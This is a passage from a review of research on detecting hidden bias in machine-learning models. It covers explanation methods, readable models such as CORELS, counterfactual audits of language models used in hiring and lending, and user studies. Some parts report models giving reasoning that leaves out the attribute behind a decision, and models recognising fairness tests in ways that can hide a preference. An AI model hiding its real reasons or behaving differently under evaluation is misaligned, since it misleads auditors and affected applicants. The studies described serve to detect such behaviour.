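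These explanations could sometimes confirm that a classifier relied on a suspected visible cue, but they were poor at revealing cues that nobody already suspected. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing heatmaps on images that contain the suspected cue, and for the output associated with that cue.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the earlier study's measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across kinds of explanation. To demonstrate this, they made an ideal set of heatmaps, which highlighted the cue exactly when they should, and a set of pure noise. On the comparison meant for unknown cues, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996.

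Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a classifier. They trained image models on simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to distinguish flawed models from clean ones. They measured its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would give 50%.

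| Explanation | Detector's accuracy, flat shapes | Detector's accuracy, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts extracted from activations | 71–74% | 57–72% |

For the 3D shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the group associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the flaw to a person. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about unknown cues and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

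The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a reviewer would notice the flaw, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether it left any trace to notice. Calling the cue "unknown" is also generous, since each detector learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as relying on one particular cue or not. A lender that could assemble such a collection would know which cue it was worried about and could test for it directly. A detector that learned from many cues and then recognised a new one would be far more useful.

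### When the cue is in plain view

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested a wider range of methods and changed what the reviewer sees. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images that showed the disease. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so the reviewer saw explanations of images with the cue. The networks' measured performance rose with that proportion and was almost perfect at 100%, so an ordinary test would have rated the most flawed model as the best.

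The researchers applied five post hoc methods to a standard network and also tested Attri-Net, a readable classifier that their group had developed. Attri-Net maps the evidence for each disease and then uses a simple formula to make its prediction from that map. For images where adding the cue changed the prediction, the researchers measured the share of the cue's pixels that appeared among the top 10% of pixels in the explanation. They also measured how much the explanation changed when the cue was added or removed.

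SHAP and Attri-Net performed best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, perhaps because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside one patch. Its success is compatible with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns the worst possible model. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way people could interpret. Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the model relied on the cue, much like the false alarms in the earlier study.

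This may partly explain the conflicting results. All four attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested use gradients, and gradient methods did badly here too. Sun and colleagues also had an easier task, since a reviewer who looks at images containing the cue might spot it, although they did not test whether people would.

A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the model's overall picture of that condition. It also appeared faintly in the picture for edema, a build-up of fluid, probably because the two conditions often occur together. Nobody had planted it there, so someone looking for a single known flaw might have missed it.

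More recently, Delzer and Bender compared ways to repair image models that rely on false cues, using small datasets in which the cue and the right answer almost always went together. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one generates images altered to change the model's decision and adds them to the training data. However, most repair methods need labels marking which images contain the cue. They tried to produce these labels automatically with SpRAy, a tool that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can spot an odd strategy, such as looking at the corner of every image. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and when very few images broke the pattern, so finding the cue was still the hard part in 2026.

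All these experiments assume an honest owner, whereas in practice a model's owner can make some post hoc explanations look innocent.

### The case for readable models

If post hoc explanations are this unreliable, one response is to stop using models that need them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment should come from models that people can read. Rudin's basic objection is that any simpler account of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation method matches the model 90% of the time, people can't tell which explanations fall in the other 10%. This objection applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but less to a counterfactual test, which shows exactly how one change to one case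 affects the model's output.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while identifying the wrong inputs. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica alleged racial bias in COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model fitted to its scores could give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions, which describes who gets high scores but cannot establish why.

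The complexity of COMPAS also makes data-entry errors more likely. It uses more than 130 items of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant has little chance of discovering that a typing error raised the score.

Rudin's alternative comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

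With λ set to 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, the algorithm produced this model:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
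4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that they treat a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and can argue about whether that is fair. Their effect on racial groups can't be seen from the rules alone, because prior offences and age are correlated with race. To measure it, someone would have to apply the rules to real people and count the outcomes for each group.

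Rudin also expects that simple, accurate models often exist, because a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large and varied collection of them probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this as a theory and admits that the simple model may be hard to find. One policy proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

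### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a readable model exposing a flaw is a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). The project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

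Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than those without it, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and that care worked well. A model that learned this pattern and was then used to decide whom to admit could send patients with asthma home, where their risk would be much higher. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose a simpler model for use on patients.

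Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from that project, covering 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. They used a model of this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted chance of death, g converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid showing the joint effect of a pair of inputs. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 grids, few enough for a doctor to look at them all.

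The asthma rule appeared again, along with two similar patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract on the same work, the old neural network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody realised this at the time because the readable rules happened not to include these patterns. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to learn about another, even if both were trained on the same records.

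The asthma curve showed an effect but not its cause, which people identified because they knew how hospitals treat such patients. They also had to decide whether the effect was a mistake. In slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana describes the unedited model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

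Once the researchers had found the rule, an expert could easily repair it by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. Retraining would undo the repair, however, because the records still contain the pattern. Dropping the asthma column before retraining might not prevent this, since the new model could recover some of the effect from a related input such as wheezing.

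Testing the neural network directly, one input at a time, could also have exposed the asthma problem in the 1990s. But the readable model's curves and grids show everything it does with asthma, while a neural network might treat asthma differently in some combination of inputs that nobody thought to test.

### Accuracy, images and text

The usual objection to readable models is that they make worse predictions. Caruana and colleagues compared several models by how likely each was to give a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. They made a similar comparison for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

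| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Curves only (readable) | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and grids (readable) | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable models were almost as accurate as the others here, and the same seems true in lending. Rudin reports that in 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A readable model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin's claim is strongest for data like this, where each input already means something to a person. Even there, good readable models take skill and computing effort to build. Before these methods existed, readable models could be considerably less accurate. On another of the 1990s pneumonia datasets, the neural network scored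 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

The size of the readmission model is a more serious problem. It used 3,956 inputs and had more than 4,000 terms, far too many for anyone to check. Caruana and colleagues instead examined the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. These explanations are exact, unlike SHAP's, but someone who reads only the top few terms could still miss a bias in a term ranked lower.

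With images, the individual inputs are pixels, which mean nothing on their own. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. These resemblances determine the answer, and in the tests Rudin describes, the networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. However, the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, so a person can see that two patches match without knowing whether the network matched them by shape, colour or background.

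Rudin's paper does not discuss language models, which may be the hardest case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, whose final author is the same Adebayo, describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. The company first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts. It then trained the model so that its score for each possible output token is a sum:

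ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here ℓ(y) is the score for token y, φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part of the score that the concepts do not account for. Since the model computes its answer this way, the contributions are exact, and a user can turn a concept up or down without retraining. The model was also trained to fill in hidden words, so deleting a word to measure its importance produces a kind of input that appeared in training.

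On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which may explain some of the gap. In separate tests across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, but the reduction did not grow with scale, and measures of interpretability improved. The part of the network that handles concepts accounts for 4% of the weights, and Guide Labs estimates that this would fall below 1% in the largest models. These results are good evidence that language models can be readable without being much weaker, although the estimate for the largest models is an extrapolation.

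Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand every part of Steerling-8B, and the layers that determine which concepts apply are as opaque as in any other language model. A concept can also carry more information than its label suggests. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be calculated correctly, but the label would mislead anyone checking for gender bias. If the lender used such a model to read applicants' letters, it could turn off a concept labelled "neighbourhood" and still get decisions that depended on neighbourhood through another concept.

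## Tests of hidden bias in language models

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to be readable, but most language models are not. Employers already use AI to screen job applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers.

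Bias is harder to find in language models than in the lender's twenty-input model. Language models read whole résumés and letters, so there is no fixed list of inputs to check. Race can show up in a name, a college or a hobby, or in writing style, which few people would think to list as an input.

An investigator can run a counterfactual test by changing one attribute of an application and comparing the model's decisions. The investigator can also check whether the attribute is among the model's stated reasons, or find where the model's activations represent the attribute and alter it there.

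### A search for biases that go unmentioned

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, combined counterfactual tests with a check of the stated reasoning. They were looking for unverbalized biases, meaning attributes that shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely gives as a reason. Earlier researchers chose the attributes to test by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice, and for a set of loan applications their program works like this:

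1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision, such as religion or tone. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
2. A second language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. A third discards any attribute whose rewrites also change something else. This step removed 42% of the candidates.
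3. The model under test decides on the original applications and explains its reasoning. If the reasoning cites an attribute in more than 30% of responses, the program drops that attribute, because its influence would not be hidden.
4. The model decides on both versions of 200 applications, then on more at each later stage. The program stops early when the evidence for an attribute is already overwhelming or when a significant result has become very unlikely, which saves about a third of the cost.
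5. For pairs in which the decision flipped, the program checks the reasoning again, and drops the attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them.

Citing an attribute means treating it as relevant to the decision. Saying that religion is "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating the applicant's religion in a summary does not.

### Counting the flips

Suppose the attribute is religion. Let b be the number of applications that the model approves only in the minority-religion version, and c the number that it approves only in the majority-religion version. Pairs with the same decision on both versions reveal nothing about which religion the model favours, so McNemar's test uses only b and c:

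χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If religion made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4 with 2,500 loan applications, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. Suppose, as an illustration consistent with this result, that 224 decisions flipped in favour of the minority religion and 131 flipped against it. The gap is (224 − 131)/2,500, or 3.7 points, and χ² with a continuity correction is (93 − 1)²/355, or 23.8. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about once in a million tries.

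That standard has to be strict because the program tests many attributes. If it tested 100 attributes that had no effect, each at the usual 5% significance level, it would raise about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of attributes, so each of the 100 would need a p-value below 0.05%. The program typically tested between 30 and 190 attributes per model. The religion result easily meets the corrected threshold.

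The models' answers are also partly random, so a few decisions would flip even if the two versions were identical. Random flips should go equally in both directions and cancel out, but because they occur, any single flipped pair is weak evidence of bias. With the illustrative counts, up to 262 of the 355 flips (131 each way) could be random. The test therefore shows that religion affected lending overall, but not which applicants it affected. To find out whether it affected a particular applicant, someone would have to run both versions of that application many times.

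Randomness also complicates the check on the reasoning, which cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Some flips were random, and the reasoning was right not to cite religion in those. But given these counts, religion must have caused at least 93 flips, or 26% of the total, so the reasoning omitted religion in at least half of the cases where it changed the decision.

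### Seven models and three tasks

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The models screened 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many models had each unverbalized bias and how large the gap was in percentage points.

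| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Religious minorities | None | 1 model, 3.7 | None |
| Proficient English speakers | None | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | None |
| Formal writers | None | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | None |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | None | None |

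The biases about language and tone are the best argument for automating the choice of attributes to test, since a standard audit of race and gender would have missed them. Gemma 3 27B rejected one applicant for a holiday loan who wrote casually about money, but approved the loan when the applicant made the same points formally. In its reasoning about the casual version, the model treated the holiday as a warning sign.

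Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest gap in lending, favouring ethnic minorities by 6.0 points. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the reasoning treated the income as suspiciously high for a janitor and as a sign of possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the reasoning treated the same income as strong. Ethnicity appeared as a reason in only 1.7% of responses where the decision changed between the paired applications.

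These results are fairly solid, but some are stronger than others. The 95% confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 reported biases include zero, even though all 52 passed the stricter McNemar test. The researchers probably calculated the intervals with a formula for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing and makes them too wide. A more serious concern is that a rewrite can change more than its target. For instance, a woman's name on a résumé from a mostly male occupation may look unusual as well as female.

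The researchers also planted biases, as in the experiments with image classifiers. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The program found 85% of the secret biases and correctly filtered out all the open ones.

The filter can hide biases from anyone using this method as a general audit. Grok mentions demographics in its reasoning far more often than the other models do. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the admissions task, the program filtered out 87% of the attributes for Grok and reported no unverbalized biases. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases still exist. Since calling an attribute irrelevant counts as citing it, a model could repeatedly dismiss race in its reasoning, favour one race anyway and pass. An auditor who wants to find every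 bias should run the counterfactual tests without the filter.

### How much stated reasoning reveals

If biased decisions usually came with biased reasoning, an auditor could read a model's reasoning instead of comparing paired applications. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two occur together in five small models, using BBQ, a standard set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people of different races at a restaurant that blows up, then asks who was responsible. With no further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell.

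A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased. The researchers compared these labels with the answers across 11 kinds of bias. The correlation was positive for most kinds but below 0.6 for all of them, and between about 0.3 and 0.56 for age, nationality and socioeconomic status. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that bias in the reasoning accounts for only 36% of the variation in the answers.

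The true link may be somewhat stronger, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, even those that went against the stereotype, and used a model that makes mistakes to label the reasoning. They also found that a model's answers generally became less biased when they gave it unbiased reasoning it had written itself, and more biased when that reasoning was biased. Reasoning can therefore affect a decision without being a complete record of what caused it.

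*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* gives a simpler demonstration by asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Training can also make reasoning less candid, as happened when Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning.

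Asking a model to reason before it answers is sometimes proposed as a way to reduce bias as well as detect it. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, using four sets of questions about gender stereotypes in which the right answer was always that nobody can tell. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's rate of right answers from 43% to 76% on one set, BBQ, but lowered Qwen2.5 32B's from 78% to 69% on another, StereoSet. The reasoning was logically coherent about as often before biased answers as before right ones, so an auditor could not rely on bad logic to identify biased answers.

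Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict from three models' activations whether the answer would match the stereotype, contradict it or be noncommittal. Most of the probes were accurate whether or not the models used step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers conclude that bias stays embedded in the network. However, the probes may be detecting only the answer a model is about to give, not a separate representation of gender bias.

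### A bias that appears only in realistic prompts

Counterfactual tests can also miss a bias if the test prompt is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the details that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a short prompt, interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

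They then added the company's name, the job locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, as a real employer might. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Women had a similar but generally smaller advantage over men.

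Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. When the three commercial models wrote out their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was responsible, so they deleted it. The gaps remained about the same size, and prompts based on General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, so the cause is still unclear.

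The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it in the conditions where gaps appeared, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also found none when they looked more closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's demographic details. For one résumé, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams on the grounds that her technical skills would transfer from government work. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because of his government background.

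### Removing race and gender from the activations

Since warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. They first found a direction for race and another for gender, using short decision scenarios from an earlier study instead of the résumés. For race, the method at each layer of the network is:

1. Average the activations for scenarios about White people, and separately for scenarios about Black people.
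2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model processes new text, move each activation v to the midpoint along u:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose White applicants average 4 along the race direction and Black applicants average 2. The midpoint is 3, so the edit moves both an applicant at 3.8 and one at 1.9 to 3. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same, including most of the model's information about the applicant's skills. The researchers did the same for gender, at every word and every layer.

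In the realistic prompts, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all cases. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation. Without the edit, the models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap even though no colleges were used to find the directions, which suggests that the directions represent race and not just particular names.

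The drawbacks varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The interview rates in the table are for the realistic prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
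| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias, but the edit probably also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient towards all candidates. Its interview rate rose by 13.5 points, which seems too much to come mainly from the correction. If one group trailed an equally large group by 12 points, bringing it level would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. An employer would have to check for such side effects before using the method, and would need a model whose activations it can edit.

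### Following race and gender through the network

Karvonen and Marks found the bias with counterfactual tests and used the activations only to repair it. They also took a first look at whether activations could reveal a bias that tests of the decisions had missed, using sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. Models in which more features related to race or gender affected the decision tended to show larger biases later, in realistic prompts. If this held up, an investigator could flag a risky model before finding the prompt that triggers its bias. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they drew no firm conclusion.

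Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, offer more direct evidence. They averaged a model's activations on statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", then subtracted the average for statements by beginners. The resulting direction represents the model's estimate of a user's expertise. To test whether it affects decisions, they added it to the activations of Gemma 2 2B during a hiring task. This raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, while subtracting the direction lowered the rate to 25%.

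Fuentes and Mueller then added phrases such as "I'm a woman" to career questions. Race and gender changed where users fell along the expertise direction but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. Income affected both. They conclude that tests of behaviour can underestimate bias, because a difference that isn't visible in one task could matter in another.

That is plausible, but reading level is a crude measure of how a model treats someone, and a better test of the answers might have found the same differences. The pattern also varied between models. Gemma 2 2B rated White and Black users as more expert than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B gave high ratings to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. All three models in the study were small, with no more than 9 billion weights.

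A repair aimed at explicit race labels can also correct mistakes that models make from indirect clues. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three models for individual units associated with race. Explicit labels such as "Black" and indirect clues such as language or country of origin involved partly different units. They then had the models guess patients' race from clinical notes that contained only indirect clues. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the units for explicit labels corrected about 80% of these mistakes, while doing the same to the units for indirect clues left many uncorrected. The units for indirect clues about Asian patients were more active in this model, so high activity did not reliably show which units caused the mistakes.

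The result from Hu and colleagues looks less encouraging than the college result from Karvonen and Marks, but the two studies are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues altered a small number of units in the last few layers, while Karvonen and Marks shifted a whole direction in every layer. Guessing a patient's race is also a different task from deciding on treatment or a job, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same units affect medical decisions.

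### The case for testing outcomes alone

Someone who cares only about whether a model treats people differently could reasonably ignore explanations. Counterfactual tests measure the decisions themselves, and a difference in the activations that never changes a decision doesn't affect who gets a job. These tests also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. The other methods depend on them too. Arcuschin and colleagues needed flipped decisions to show that the model's reasoning had left something out, and Karvonen and Marks needed them to show that their edit worked.

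The audit by Gao and colleagues shows that such tests can detect bias even when a model gives only a one-word answer, with no reasoning to read. They tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White applicants (χ² ≈ 186). Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants.

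OpenAI's models went from favouring White applicants in 2023 to favouring Black applicants in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, did not clearly favour either group. Within about a year, an explanation of the 2023 model would have been misleading about OpenAI's newer models, but the test needed no changes.

Outcome tests can also give evidence that a model has little or no bias. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a gap much above half a point.

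The same study also shows how an audit can go wrong. When the models saw four copies of an application under different names, they ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They also ranked copies equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, but a test that always ends in a tie cannot reveal one. When the applications also varied in quality, the models rarely identified the test.

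In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, a gap of 0.32 rating points between Black and White names arose because the names had appeared on different applications. It shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. Their prompts were also short, and the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found had appeared only after they added realistic detail. Finding little bias with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that a system running on an employer's own instructions is unbiased.

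The more basic weakness of outcome testing is that somebody has to choose what to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues reduce this problem but don't solve it, because their program can test only the attributes that a language model proposes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) removed names from résumés in a study set in Singapore and found that 18 models could still infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women, the opposite of what most American studies found. An employer in Singapore that relied on an American audit could therefore expect the wrong bias. A model may be able to infer an attribute without using it, as *Beyond the Name* (2026) points out in its own study of anonymised résumés, so showing that the model uses the attribute still requires testing its decisions.

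Outcome tests also reveal little about causes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined 29 models across 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. To find the source of these effects, the researchers compared ten models with their versions from before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and social norms. Post-training had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and made the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large.

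This comparison is the strongest part of their explanation. It is an outcome test, though it requires access to the earlier version. The researchers then looked for a reason in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family they studied with fully open data. Examples that support equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. The activations are consistent with this explanation, since post-training shifted the representation of disability in the later layers towards rejection. But the link to the data is a correlation within one model family, and training a model on more balanced data would be a better test.

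Knowing the cause matters most when choosing a repair. An employer that knew only about the gaps could switch models or add a warning to the prompt, but the warnings that Karvonen and Marks tried stopped working in realistic conditions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias either, and may have increased it in some models. If Wang, Shen and Thaler are right about the data, a developer could add examples about disability and repeat the post-training, but would then need to run the same counterfactual tests to check whether the penalty had gone.

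## Studies of people who use explanations to look for bias

An accurate explanation doesn't help an employer or lender if the person reading it draws the wrong conclusion. Several research teams have tested how people use explanations by showing them a model's predictions and measuring whether they notice a bias and whether their own decisions become fairer. Most used simple linear models, which are easy to explain accurately, so the failures they found mostly come from how people read the explanations.

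People in these studies saw two kinds of information: explanations of single decisions (for example, that an applicant's college lowered her score) and displays of group outcomes (for example, that the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women).

### Four styles of explanation

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read six predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend, from a model trained on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, and rated the fairness of each from 1 to 7. Every participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

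- Input influence: the weight the model gives to each input, drawn as rows of plus and minus signs.
- Demographic: for each category, such as an age group, the share of people in the training data whose outcome matched the prediction.
- Sensitivity: the changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction.
- Case-based: the number of people in the training data with identical details, and the share of them who had the predicted outcome.

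Input influence and demographic explanations describe the whole model, while sensitivity and case-based explanations justify a single prediction.

The researchers also varied the unfairness in two ways. First, half the participants saw a model that was trained on the raw data and gave race a weight of 0.177, while the other half saw one that was trained on adjusted data and gave race a weight of −0.036. Second, two of each participant's six cases came from a small set in which changing the defendant's race had reversed the prediction of the model trained on the raw data.

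On average, participants rated the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one, and the race-dependent cases as less fair than the others. Explanations of single predictions made the race-dependent cases stand out more. This effect was clearest when comparing sensitivity with input influence explanations (p = 0.02) and weaker in the other comparisons.

Sensitivity explanations, the most effective kind, showed readers that the prediction would have been reversed if the defendant had been of another race. An auditor would have found the same thing by running a counterfactual test on the model. The result for case-based explanations is harder to interpret because the race-dependent predictions were all close calls, with an average confidence of 52%. Some participants complained that barely half of the matching defendants had reoffended, and they could have rated those predictions as unfair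 without thinking about race.

About a third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair. An explanation can show people that a model uses race, but they may still disagree about whether it should. The study has no group without explanations, so it can compare the four styles but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation.

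### When the model uses a proxy

The explanations in that experiment could mention race by name. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that mention only a proxy. They took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. One model took the borrower's gender as an input. Another took an invented university instead, and could use women's colleges as a proxy for gender.

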